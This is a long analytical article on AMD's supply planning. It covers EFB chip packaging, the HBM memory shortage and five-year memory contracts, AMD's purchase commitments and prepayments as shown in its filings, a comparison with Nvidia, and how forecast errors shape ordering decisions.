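Much of the announcement concerned a packaging method called elevated fanout bridge (EFB). AMD is developing and qualifying a new wafer-based version with ASE and SPIL. It has already qualified a panel-based version with Powertech and describes it as the industry's first.

EFB joins two neighbouring chips with a small piece of silicon that carries dense wiring. This bridge sits in a moulded layer under the edges of the chips, and copper pillars around it carry power and the less demanding connections straight down. The finished module then goes onto a substrate. The method is called "elevated" because the bridge is above the substrate. Intel's EMIB instead buries the bridge in a cavity inside the substrate, which makes the substrate harder to manufacture.

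EFB differs most from CoWoS-S, in which silicon extends under all the chips. EFB uses silicon only at the joins, which saves material and makes large packages easier to build. It is much more similar to CoWoS-L, which also places bridges in a moulded layer. The important difference for AMD is that TSMC controls the supply of CoWoS, while ASE, SPIL and Powertech can each make EFB for AMD.

AMD used an earlier form of EFB to connect processors to HBM in its Instinct MI200 accelerators, launched in 2021. The first product announced for the new version is Venice, a CPU. AMD says EFB will give Venice faster and more efficient connections between its chips, and Powertech's chairman linked the panel version to high-volume production of processors like Venice. AMD did not say in its announcement that any current Instinct accelerator will move to EFB.

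EFB can still help with accelerators indirectly. If Venice needs this kind of dense packaging and AMD gets it from ASE and Powertech, AMD can keep its CoWoS allocation for the MI455X and its successors. This matters more if AI agents increase demand for CPUs as much as Su expects. A second source of dense packaging also protects AMD against problems at a single supplier and strengthens its bargaining position with TSMC. Panels may also lower the cost.

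The largest accelerators will be harder to move. Wei said in October that he believed no other company was making five-reticle packages in volume. He has an interest in saying so, but size is a real obstacle because large packages bend as they heat and cool, which breaks joints. TSMC may also be becoming less willing to let rivals take packaging work. In July Wei was glad to see other companies take it on, but Zhang reports him saying in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

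### When AMD has to commit

Packaging capacity generally takes less time to build than wafer capacity, which needs three to five years to reach full output at a new factory. The wiring in a package is much coarser than the circuits on a leading-edge chip, so a packaging line doesn't need EUV machines and has far fewer steps. The time depends heavily on whether a building already exists. TSMC bought a former display factory in Tainan from Innolux in August 2024 and was installing packaging machines there the following year. Building on an empty site takes longer. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028, a little over two years later.

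Suppose AMD wants extra wafer and packaging capacity to be ready at the start of 2030. TSMC would have to begin the wafer factory by the start of 2027. A packaging company could begin a plant on an empty site in the second half of 2027, or equip an existing building in 2028. These dates leave little time for delays or for raising the yield, but they suggest that AMD can settle packaging volumes about a year after wafer volumes, when it knows more about its orders. The lead time for substrate plants is probably between those for wafer factories and packaging plants. Substrate plants need their own land, buildings and specialised machines, and customers have to test the product before they accept it.

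The shorter lead time also explains why AMD put money into packaging in 2026. Unlike a new wafer factory, a new packaging line in an existing building could help with the shortage in 2027 and 2028. TSMC uses the same flexibility. Wei said in July that the company moves spending between wafer production and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is, and therefore gives only a broad range for packaging spending.

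The advantage disappears when the packaging method is new. In July 2026, a few quarters after TSMC announced its pilot line for CoPoS, Wei said the technology needed about another year to mature. TrendForce expects mass production in the second half of 2028, and DIGITIMES's *魏哲家3金句* (2026) reports in its headline that Wei told shareholders in June that volume production was at least two years away. Moving from a pilot line to volume production would then take about as long as building a wafer factory and starting production. AMD's work with ASE and Powertech on new forms of EFB has to start similarly early.

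AMD also has to choose the packaging method well before it needs the capacity. The positions of the bumps on a chip and the circuits that send signals between chips have to suit the package, so moving a finished design from CoWoS to EFB would mean reworking parts of it and repeating the tests. For an accelerator due in 2029, AMD would probably have to choose between CoWoS and EFB in 2026 or 2027, even though it could wait until 2028 to order some of the packaging machines.

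## Memory: the supply AMD wants to secure for longest

The packaging lines AMD is helping to pay for will need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In 2026 all three were short of almost every kind of memory, and they were asking customers to sign contracts of about five years instead of the one-year contracts buyers were used to.

### How memory makers build an HBM stack

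HBM is a form of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. A DRAM chip stores each bit, a 0 or 1, as electric charge in a tiny cell. Memory makers build billions of these cells on each chip and many chips on each wafer.

For HBM, the maker also etches thousands of narrow holes into each chip and fills them with copper so signals can travel straight through the silicon. It fixes the wafer to a temporary support, grinds the back until the silicon is thinner than a human hair, adds tiny bumps and cuts the chips apart. Machines then stack the chips on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. The common version of HBM4 has 12 layers of memory and 2,048 data connections to the processor, compared with 64 for an ordinary DDR5 module.

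HBM uses more wafer area per bit than DDR5 for two main reasons. Its copper connections and wide interface take up room that could have held memory cells. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the other 11. In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at three to one, meaning that a wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5. According to Otto (2026), in *Micron*, the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put it at more than three to one by May 2026. Bhatia also said the ratio was rising with each generation, so AMD will need more wafer area for each gigabyte in its later accelerators.

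### Why PCs and ordinary servers run short too

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same clean rooms and much of the same machinery. Suppose a factory makes 100 units of DDR5 and its owner moves a tenth of the wafers to HBM. The factory now makes 90 units of DDR5 and about 3.3 of HBM. It processes as many wafers as before, but its total output has fallen by almost 7%.

The effect extends to storage. Micron said in June 2026 that memory makers were also converting clean-room space from NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, to DRAM. It had warned the previous December that a memory shortage might limit PC sales. AMD is exposed too, because a PC maker that can't get DRAM needs fewer of AMD's laptop processors, and every EPYC server needs DDR5.

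Micron's accounts show that the shortage had spread to memory for phones and PCs. Its gross margin on that memory (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) was 87% in the quarter that ended in May 2026, up from 24% a year earlier (Micron, 2026). If the cost of each chip had stayed the same, the change in margin would mean prices had risen nearly sixfold. Costs per bit usually fall over a year, so the true rise was probably somewhat smaller.

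Micron's cloud business, which includes its HBM, had a margin of 83%, slightly lower than its margin in phones and PCs. A memory maker gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it makes. When ordinary DRAM is this profitable, HBM buyers such as AMD have to pay a great deal to make the switch worthwhile for the memory maker.

### How much memory a gigawatt order needs

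A one-gigawatt order of MI455X systems would require AMD to secure roughly 144 petabytes of HBM4 memory. AMD says each MI455X accelerator has 432 gigabytes, and the order would include about 333,000 of them, assuming each accounts for three kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, networking, cooling and electrical losses.

- 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3 kilowatts = about 333,000 accelerators
- 333,000 accelerators × 432 gigabytes = about 144 million gigabytes, or 144 petabytes

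At 36 gigabytes per stack, each accelerator carries 12 stacks, and the order needs four million. The answer is inversely proportional to the power assumption:

| Total power per accelerator | Accelerators per gigawatt | HBM4 needed | 36-gigabyte stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW | 500,000 | 216 petabytes | 6 million |
| 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 173 petabytes | 4.8 million |
| 3 kW | 333,000 | 144 petabytes | 4 million |
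| 4 kW | 250,000 | 108 petabytes | 3 million |

The 200-kilowatt rack in the earlier example works out at about 2.8 kilowatts per accelerator, or 156 petabytes.

How the contract defines a gigawatt can matter as much as the hardware. If cooling and power losses account for 0.5 of the three kilowatts, and the customer counts only the power its computers draw, the figure to use is 2.5 kilowatts. AMD then needs 20% more memory for an order that both companies still call one gigawatt.

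Later accelerators will change how much memory each gigawatt needs. If one drew 50% more power than the MI455X and carried twice the memory, AMD would ship a third fewer accelerators per gigawatt but need 192 petabytes of memory, a third more than with the MI455X.

If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5, the wafers used for 144 petabytes of HBM could have made 432 petabytes of DDR5. That would be enough for 27 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each, or roughly a tenth of the PCs sold worldwide in a year. The estimate excludes the DDR5 that the racks' CPUs also need.

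### The shortage and the factories meant to end it

Memory makers sell most of their HBM before the year they make it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire 2026 output. Micron had agreed on price and volume for all its 2026 HBM by December 2025. Samsung said on 29 October 2026 that it had finished its HBM supply talks for 2027, Park reports. A company that wants a large volume of HBM for 2028 therefore has to secure it by the end of 2027, and the new multi-year contracts are moving that deadline earlier.

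Micron has pushed back its forecasts for the end of the shortage. In December 2025 it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026, and in June 2026 beyond 2027. In June it also expected the industry's supply to improve gradually in 2028, but couldn't see when supply would catch up with demand. By the autumn it expected even tighter supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). The June and autumn forecasts are compatible if new factories add output but demand grows faster. Micron has an interest in making customers worry about supply, but its financial results support its account of the shortage. Revenue in the latest quarter was $54.2 billion, almost five times that of a year earlier, and overall gross margin reached 87%.

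SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are building new memory capacity, but little of it can add to supply before 2028. The Korean dates below are the ones SK Hynix and Samsung gave in 2025, and Micron's are from December 2025.

| Company | Site | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | Clean room opened in October 2025; output builds up from 2026 |
| SK Hynix | First factory at Yongin, South Korea | Clean room ready in 2027 |
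| Samsung | P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Operating in 2028 |
| Micron | HBM packaging plant, Singapore | Meaningful HBM supply in 2027 |
| Micron | First new Idaho factory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron | Second new Idaho factory | Operating by the end of 2028 |
| Micron | First New York factory | Supply from 2030 |

The first wafers from Micron's new Idaho factory, due in mid-2027, are unlikely to add much HBM before 2028, because Micron still has to stack and test the chips and AMD has to approve the product.

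The dates can move in either direction. Micron brought its first Idaho factory forward from the second half of 2027 by ordering machines early and speeding up installation. In June, however, it listed permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled construction workers among the things that slow building down. Each new DRAM process also adds fewer extra bits per wafer than the last, so more of the growth in memory supply has to come from new buildings.

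Memory is therefore on much the same timetable as wafers. Micron planned to start building its second Idaho factory in 2026 and have it running by the end of 2028. That is two to three years, not counting any time needed to reach full output.

### What AMD has secured

Su signed the March memorandum with Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division. It covers HBM4 for the MI455X, DDR5 for servers and possible foundry work (Hwang, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 전영현과 재회…삼성전자와 AI 반도체 협력 논의*). The published terms list products but no volumes, prices or end date. AMD's planners could therefore count on Samsung as a supplier for this generation, but could not tell from the memorandum how many accelerators Samsung would supply with memory.

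On 7 October Su met SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung, then spent more than three hours at Samsung with Jun and other executives, including the head of memory sales strategy. Kwon and Hwang point out that Nvidia takes a large share of SK Hynix's HBM, while Samsung is trying to sell to several customers. AMD therefore probably has more bargaining power at Samsung, which is consistent with the longer meeting there. Neither meeting produced an announced contract. Tom's Hardware, again drawing on Chosun Biz, reports that Su made the trip to secure more HBM than AMD already had.

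AMD mentioned its long-term memory agreements in November when asked about the rising price of HBM, which suggests that they give it some protection on price. That protection can't be complete, because Park reports that AMD was also talking to large cloud customers about sharing the extra cost.

It is unclear whether AMD is among the customers Samsung has signed. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July Samsung had completed five-year agreements with five large data centre customers and was close to finishing five more. By late October it had completed ten and was negotiating with another ten. Industry guesses put Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the first five customers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom among the next five. These guesses did not include AMD.

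Several of the presumed signatories also buy AMD's accelerators. Their contracts could make it harder for AMD to secure memory, because wafers Samsung has committed to server memory for a cloud company can't be used for AMD's HBM.

### Why memory makers want longer contracts

The memory business has long gone through booms and gluts. Demand rises, every maker builds at once, and two or three years later there is too much memory and the price collapses. Park (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, describes this happening after the boom of 2018 and again in 2023, after the pandemic rush for electronics. Ordinary DRAM from one maker is much like DRAM from another, so no maker can keep its price up for long when the others are cutting theirs. Most of a factory's cost has also been spent by the time it opens, which gives the owner a reason to keep producing in a glut.

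Older contracts gave memory makers little protection. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in August that the industry's "long-term agreements" had been misnamed. They lasted 12 months and did not oblige customers to buy, according to Park (2026), in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*. A customer could promise to buy during a shortage and leave when prices fell, after the maker had already built the factory.

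A shortage is the best time for memory makers to change this, because buyers have few alternatives. In 2023–25, long-term agreements typically covered 20% to 30% of the industry's supply, according to Wallstreetcn's *详解存储长协* (2026), which draws on a Goldman Sachs comparison. By October 2026, the leading makers had committed as much as 70% of their capacity to AI and cloud companies under three- to five-year agreements, according to Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026).

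### What the new contracts contain

The three makers have settled on a similar length but differ in how tightly they bind the customer.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, extended by one year every year | Usually five years | Mostly 2026 to the end of 2030; three years for carmakers |
| Coverage | 60–70% of planned DRAM and NAND capacity | About ten customers; roughly 50–60% of supply | 16 contracts signed by June, with about 20% of DRAM volume and a third of NAND; aims for at least half of revenue |
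| Price | Minimum prices for standard products | Varies by customer and product | Minimum and maximum prices in the largest contracts |
| Money in advance | Prepayments, about a quarter received by August | Deposits vary by customer | $22 billion, of which about $18 billion is cash |

With Samsung's yearly extension, a contract that in 2026 runs to 2030 will in 2027 run to 2031. The customer always has about five years of contracted supply ahead, which is very close to the horizon Su described.

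Few of the contracts fix a price for five years. Park reports that the two sides usually renegotiate prices every year or half-year, within limits. Wallstreetcn notes that some of the new contracts set a minimum price but no maximum, so the buyer bears the full risk of a further rise but benefits from a fall only until the price reaches the minimum.

Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. Its contracts are take-or-pay, so customers must pay for specific volumes over the whole period whether or not they take them. For existing products, the maximum price in the largest contracts is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026. The minimum price guarantees Micron a gross margin well above its best quarter in any earlier boom. About $4 billion of the $22 billion is in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. S&P Global (2026) says the cash deposits are unrestricted,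 so Micron can presumably spend them on new factories immediately.

Micron's figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum price. Fourteen of the 16 contracts guarantee about $100 billion at minimum prices over the four and a half years to the end of 2030, or about $22 billion a year. All 16 cover between a fifth and a third of Micron's volume, depending on the product. At prices from the quarter that ended in May 2026, that share of revenue would be $33 billion to $55 billion a year. The minimum therefore seems to be between 40% and two-thirds of those prices. If costs stayed the same, Micron's gross margin at the minimum would be 62% to 77%. Its margin peaked at about 61% in the 2018 boom, so Micron's description of the minimum suggests that the margin would be in the upper part of that range.

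AMD has not published the terms of its agreements, and Micron's terms may be stricter than most. SK Hynix has kept more freedom to vary terms by customer.

### The case for signing

The main reason for a buyer to sign a contract is to secure supply. Wallstreetcn reports that contracts already cover more than 90% of Samsung's advanced HBM capacity. A large buyer without one would have to compete for the rest at market prices. If AMD is 5% short of HBM on a one-gigawatt order, about 17,000 accelerators go unfinished, and the processor chips and packaging capacity AMD had arranged for them go unused.

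A contract with a maximum price also makes AMD's costs easier to predict, which helps it quote for orders it will deliver over several years. Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, says in Park (2026), *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가…AI가 바꾼 메모리 공급계약*, that as more of the industry's output comes under contract, the rest of the market gets smaller and its price may rise further. Each new contract therefore makes it somewhat riskier for other buyers to wait.

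The case for long-term commitments is also technical. Memory makers increasingly join work on a new accelerator at the design stage and stay through testing and mass production. Micron plans a standard version of HBM4E, the next generation, followed by versions for particular customers. A memory maker is more likely to assign engineers to a custom product if the customer has promised to buy it for several years.

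### The case against being tied in

A five-year contract lasts much longer than a generation of HBM. AMD went from HBM3E to HBM4 in about a year, and Micron expects to make HBM4E in volume in 2027. A contract signed in 2026 for a fixed amount of HBM4 would leave AMD paying in 2030 for memory that its newest accelerators might not be able to use. AMD can avoid this if the contract sets the commitment in wafers, bits or money and lets AMD choose the product later. However, Micron's maximum price applies to existing products, so a customer may have a guaranteed volume for 2030 but no limit on the price of the generation it will want by then.

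The other danger is buying at the top of the market. Investors were already nervous about this. MarketWatch reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip company shares, fell by about a third in August before it began to recover, and that in early October Samsung and SK Hynix shares were still around 30% below their July highs. If memory prices fell by three-quarters, a customer with a minimum price like Micron's would pay well over the market rate, while a rival that hadn't signed could build the same accelerator for less.

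Some customers may be able to stop paying. Mehrotra says Micron's contracts have no clause that lets the buyer out, but long contracts in other industries have ended early when demand fell. LG Energy Solution, which makes electric-car batteries, lost a 9.6 trillion won supply contract with Ford and a 3.9 trillion won contract with another customer. Roh Keun-chang of Hyundai Motor Securities argues that memory is different, because battery demand depends on consumers buying cars, while AI memory depends on the long-term investment plans of very large companies. That difference is real but may not last five years. Carmakers had long-term investment plans too, and cloud companies will keep to theirs only if people eventually pay for the AI services. The cash deposits are probably a better safeguard for the memory makers, who already have the money.

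AMD has the strongest reason to make a firm commitment for 2027 and 2028, when supply looks tightest and it knows which accelerators it will be selling. It has less reason to do so for 2029 and 2030. By then Samsung's P5, SK Hynix's Yongin factory and both of Micron's new Idaho factories should all be producing, and in past cycles such simultaneous expansion led to a glut. A contract that suited AMD would fix volumes in the early years and leave more room to change the product and the amount later. Memory makers have little reason to offer that during a shortage, because they most need a guaranteed buyer in the later years.

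## How a plan becomes a binding commitment

AMD can change its forecast for 2030 at no cost, but a five-year memory contract on Micron's terms would be very hard to leave. Buyers and suppliers can also choose arrangements between these two, which split the cost of a wrong forecast in different ways. AMD's accounts show how much of its plan it had turned into obligations by mid-2026 and when it has to pay.

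### From a forecast to a shareholding

Suppose AMD expects to buy $1 billion of parts from one supplier in 2029 but then needs only $600 million worth. The companies' prior agreement determines who pays for the mistake.

A rolling forecast is a list of expected purchases that the buyer updates every month or quarter, adding a new period at the end each time. The nearest period usually becomes a firm order, and the buyer can revise everything after it. If AMD had given the supplier only a forecast for 2029, the supplier would bear the whole loss on any capacity it built. AMD would get no promise of supply in return, though the supplier might build with AMD's needs in mind.

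If AMD reserves capacity and then doesn't order, it loses some or all of any fee it paid. The supplier bears the rest of the loss but can offer the capacity to someone else, which is easy during a shortage.

A prepayment puts more of AMD's money at risk. AMD pays before the supplier has made anything. In return, the supplier reserves capacity and usually repays the money by deducting part of it from each bill. If AMD orders less than it planned, some of the prepayment is left over, and the contract determines whether the supplier refunds it, carries it forward or keeps it. AMD's money is also tied up if the supplier finishes the factory late or goes bankrupt, even if demand for AMD's chips holds up.

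If AMD needs less than it forecast under a minimum-volume contract, such as Micron's take-or-pay agreements, AMD bears the loss up to the minimum and the supplier bears the loss above it. In return, the supplier must deliver and may accept a price cap. Some take-or-pay contracts let the buyer collect the goods later, which helps with parts that keep their value but much less with an old generation of HBM.

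AMD can also buy machines and install them in the supplier's factory. It pays for them before the factory makes any parts, and it can recover the cost only by using or selling them. The supplier provides the building and staff, so it also loses money if the line is idle. AMD can ask for first claim on the line's output. It can also ask for a lower price per part, because the supplier doesn't have to recover the cost of the machines.

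Buying shares in a supplier ties AMD to it the longest but may secure the least supply, because shareholders have no right to a company's products unless a separate contract gives them one. If demand for AI chips fell, the shares would probably fall too, although a supplier with many other customers could do well even if AMD's own orders were disappointing. The supplier never has to repay the money, but it gives up part of its ownership and future profits.

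The table applies invented but plausible terms to the example.

| Arrangement | Terms | Cost to AMD of needing 40% less |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling forecast | None | Nothing |
| Reservation | $50 million fee, credited as AMD buys | $20 million |
| Prepayment | $300 million, credited at 30% of each bill | Up to $120 million |
| Take-or-pay contract | Minimum purchase of $800 million | Up to $200 million |
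| Machines at the supplier | $200 million | About $80 million of idle machinery |
| Shareholding | $200 million | Depends on the supplier's share price |

Different terms would change the order, and companies often combine several arrangements, as Micron does with minimum volumes and deposits.

How tightly a contract binds AMD also depends on the market. In 2026 AMD could probably have got out of a wafer order fairly easily, because other customers were waiting for the capacity. If demand for AI chips fell across the industry, TSMC would have nobody else to sell the wafers to, so it would have much more reason to hold AMD to its contract.

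### What AMD had committed to by June 2026

Companies list their purchase commitments in the notes to their accounts. These commitments may not appear as liabilities on the balance sheet, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and contingencies*. AMD generally owes TSMC nothing for a wafer until TSMC delivers it, even if AMD can no longer cancel the order.

AMD had $30.3 billion of these commitments on 27 June 2026, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the American financial regulator. In September 2024 the total was $4.3 billion, according to *AMD 10-K filed February 4, 2026 (FY25)*, an online summary of AMD's annual report. The total grew sevenfold in 21 months, while quarterly revenue grew by about 70%.

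| $ billion | Late 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total commitments | 4.3 (September) | 12.1 | 12.2 | 30.3 |
| Revenue in the quarter | 6.8 (September) | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Commitments ÷ quarterly revenue | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Inventory | 5.7 (December) | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Prepaid expenses and other current assets | 2.0 (December) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

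Most of the increase came in the first quarter of 2026. The total rose from $12.2 billion in December to $25.7 billion by the end of March, according to *Unrecorded Unconditional Purchase Obligation*, a page on opencapital.sh, which compiles figures from company filings. Of that, $18.3 billion was due before the end of the year. AMD was preparing to ship the MI455X and the Helios rack in the second half of 2026, so it was probably ordering parts it needed within months.

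AMD says the commitments are mainly for wafers, substrates and components, together with several years of cloud computing capacity, software and technology licences. It doesn't say how much is for each. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the third quarter listed wafers and substrates but not components. AMD may have added the word because it had begun ordering large quantities of memory or rack parts in advance, but it doesn't explain the change in either filing.

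The total is a poor measure of chip supply because it includes contracts in which AMD has agreed to pay cloud companies for computing capacity. AMD expects to use this capacity itself or pass it on to others. The amount it owes can also fall if the cloud company cuts the capacity or sells it to someone else.

AMD describes its commitments for wafers and parts as orders it can't cancel and contracts with minimum amounts, where cancelling would bring significant penalties. It also says it works continually with suppliers on the timing of deliveries and payments. So "unconditional" is a little too strong, even for these commitments. A supplier that wants AMD's next order may well let it take the current one six months late, though AMD would still have to pay for it.

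The total also leaves out several large obligations:

- $4.5 billion of leases, mostly for data centres and other buildings, that had not begun by 27 June
- another $9.5 billion of data centre leases that AMD signed after that date, with terms of up to 16 years
- guarantees under which AMD could have to pay up to $4.1 billion of data centre rent
- up to $5 billion of investments that AMD agreed to after that date, subject to conditions, and expects to make by the end of its 2028 financial year

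The total also excludes forecasts and any reservations that don't oblige AMD to pay a minimum. The March memorandum with Samsung probably added nothing to it either.

### How far ahead the payments run

AMD has to pay 57% of the June 2026 total in the second half of 2026 and 76% by the end of 2027. The table compares this payment schedule with the one from nine months earlier.

| Financial year in which payment is due | Commitments at 27 September 2025 | Commitments at 27 June 2026 |
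|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2025 | $3.8 billion | – |
| 2026 | $4.0 billion | $17.4 billion (second half only) |
| 2027 | $1.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 2028 | $1.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2029 | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2030 and later | $0.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Total | $12.1 billion | $30.3 billion |

Su's planning horizon begins three years ahead, which is mid-2029 for the June 2026 figures. If AMD pays evenly through each year, about $3.3 billion, or 11% of the total, is due after that. The same calculation for September 2025 gives $2.2 billion, or 18%. By this estimate, the amount due three or more years ahead grew by half, but its share of the total fell.

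Part of the fall comes from a change in what AMD counts. The 2025 total included leases that had not yet begun, but the 2026 total leaves out $4.5 billion of such leases, which run for six to 11 years. If AMD pays for them evenly from the end of 2026, adding them back raises the 2026 share to between 17% and 20%. So the share has probably stayed about the same, and there is no good evidence that it has grown.

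The later payments may be for cloud and software contracts rather than chips. In September 2025, the amounts due in 2027, 2028 and 2029 were almost equal, at a little over $1 billion a year. In the 2026 figures, the amounts due in 2028 and 2029 are also close to each other. Such even amounts look more like regular cloud and software payments than chip orders from a company that expects to grow quickly. If this reading is right, AMD had very few binding orders for wafers, packaging or memory beyond 2027.

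These commitments are small compared with what AMD would need to meet its own growth target. AMD's *2025 Annual Report* sets a target of more than 35% revenue growth a year over the next three to five years, the same period as Su's planning horizon. At 35% a year, revenue would grow from $34.6 billion in 2025 to about $63 billion in 2027 and $115 billion in 2029. In the first half of 2026, the cost of making AMD's products was about 44% of revenue. At the same ratio, that cost would be about $28 billion in 2027 and $51 billion in 2029. The commitments in the table cover at most 20% of the 2027 cost and 5% of the 2029 cost, and less if part of the money is for cloud computing.

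By June 2026, AMD had extended its planning much further ahead than its contracts. Su's remark is still meaningful, since a forecast alone can influence what TSMC builds, and AMD can't yet order precisely for accelerators it hasn't finished designing.

However, AMD's contracts were getting longer in the months before Su spoke. Its commitments due in 2027 rose from $2.7 billion at the end of March to $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to opencapital.sh's *Purchase commitments, Due in 2027*. Over the same period, the amount due in 2028 or later rose from about $4.6 billion to $7.4 billion. Anything AMD signed after June would add to these totals, possibly including some of the long-term memory agreements it mentioned in November.

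AMD also seems to be buying parts well before it sells the finished products. It had $17.4 billion to pay in the second half of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, and it expected another record in the fourth, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue is slightly higher and costs stay at 44% of revenue, the products AMD sells in those six months will have cost about $12 billion. Cloud and software bills account for some of the difference between that and the $17.4 billion. The rest is probably for products AMD will sell in 2027, when Su expects supply to increase substantially. That is consistent with ordering one or two quarters ahead, which AMD would need to do even without a longer plan.

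### Prepayments and inventory

AMD doesn't list its prepayments to suppliers separately, but it reported in its June 2026 filing that prepaid expenses and other assets used about $1.0 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, mainly because of prepayments under supply agreements. The figure for the first half of 2025 was $377 million.

AMD's balance sheet roughly shows how far ahead these prepayments reach. Accountants class an asset as current if the company expects to use it within about a year. AMD's prepaid expenses and other current assets rose by about $0.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Its other non-current assets rose by $2.5 billion, but about $1.6 billion of that came from growth in long-term shareholdings and as much as $0.5 billion from new leases. Some or all of the remaining $0.4 billion or so could be prepayments for supply more than a year away.

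These sums are modest for the industry. Micron's 16 long-term contracts included about $18 billion in cash deposits. That averages $1.1 billion per contract, about as much as AMD added to its prepayments to all its suppliers in half a year. Deposits varied widely between Micron's customers, and AMD may have paid more since June. Even so, AMD had paid suppliers in advance much less than the biggest memory buyers had.

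Inventory is supply that AMD has already bought, so AMD bears the whole loss if nobody wants it. In June 2026 it was $8.5 billion, about 27% more than a year earlier, while quarterly revenue had grown by 50%. About $5.3 billion of it was unfinished products, which is normal because the chips take a long time to make. The inventory of finished products had barely increased since September 2025. AMD was ordering much more without accumulating unsold chips, as one would expect during a shortage.

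### The "tens of billions"

The "tens of billions" that Su reportedly plans to invest appear in the headlines of both MarketWatch and JRJ. MarketWatch's article doesn't say over what period the money would be spent, what form the spending would take, or whether it includes the $10 billion for Taiwan.

If Su was counting purchases from suppliers, AMD had already passed her figure of "tens of billions", with $30.3 billion of commitments in June. If she was counting investment in new capacity, the figure suggests at least $20 billion, which is more than AMD's known plans add up to. The Taiwan pledge and the later $5 billion of investment commitments come to $15 billion if they don't overlap. AMD doesn't say who will receive the $5 billion, which could go to customers or other companies outside its supply chain.

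AMD could afford a $20 billion programme over several years but would struggle to pay for it in one. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its operations had brought in $5.3 billion during the previous six months. At that pace, spending $5 billion a year for four years would take a little under half of its operating cash flow. AMD also replaced a $3 billion credit line with a $5 billion one in May, the month it announced the Taiwan plan, and had not drawn on the new line by the end of June.

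The "tens of billions" therefore most plausibly refer to a plan covering several years, possibly including the Taiwan money. For now they are a statement of intent, which is weaker than a reservation because AMD has not named a supplier, a specific amount or a date.

### How AMD compares with Nvidia

Nvidia buys many of the same things as AMD from the same suppliers. At the end of October 2025, it had $50.3 billion of commitments for inventory, supply and manufacturing capacity, about four times AMD's total two months later. AMD's commitments were growing faster in percentage terms, according to the summary of its annual report.

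AMD had committed more relative to sales. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $57.0 billion, so its commitments equalled about 0.9 quarters of revenue. AMD's equalled 1.2 quarters in December 2025 and 2.6 quarters in June 2026. Part of the difference comes from the cloud and software contracts in AMD's total, and part from AMD ordering parts for a new rack-scale product that had not yet brought in any revenue. Nvidia's figure is more than a year old, and the company has probably committed far more since.

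If AI demand fell, a high ratio would leave AMD with more to pay for each dollar of sales. A foundry or memory maker planning a new factory cares about how much a customer will buy in total, so a high ratio doesn't give AMD more influence over what suppliers build. Based on the late-2025 figures, Nvidia could offer its suppliers about four times as much guaranteed business as AMD.

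## What a wrong forecast costs

In mid-2026, AMD had few contracts that ran to 2029, so it stood to lose little if demand in 2029 fell short of its forecast. Longer contracts would increase the possible loss, because a modest error in the forecast growth rate compounds into a very large error in volume over several years.

### Why distance matters

Suppose AMD sells 100 units of a product this year, and its planners can't tell whether demand will grow 35% or 60% a year.

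| Years ahead | Demand at 35% a year | Demand at 60% a year | Gap between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 160 | 19% |
| 2 | 182 | 256 | 40% |
| 3 | 246 | 410 | 66% |
| 4 | 332 | 655 | 97% |
| 5 | 448 | 1,049 | 134% |

After one year, the higher forecast is 19% above the lower one, a gap AMD might cover from stock or with a rushed order. After five years, demand has multiplied by 4.5 at the lower rate and by 10.5 at the higher one. The higher forecast is then 2.3 times the lower, a difference of about 600 units.

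AMD would notice the error long before the fifth year, but it might not be able to act on it. Suppose its supplier needs firm orders three years in advance, and AMD has ordered for 35% growth. When demand reaches 160 after one year, AMD can raise its order for the fourth year. But its orders for the two years before that are fixed, so it will be 74 units short in the second year and 164 short in the third.

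### How much to order when the forecast may be wrong

The newsvendor rule is economists' standard way to decide how much to order when demand is uncertain. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses sales by buying too few and is left with unsold papers by buying too many.

Let c_u be the profit lost on each unit the buyer is short, and c_o the loss on each unit it can't use. Ordering one more unit gains c_u if demand exceeds the order, and loses c_o if it doesn't. The buyer should keep adding units until the expected gain equals the expected loss. At that point, the probability that demand stays within the order is c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o).

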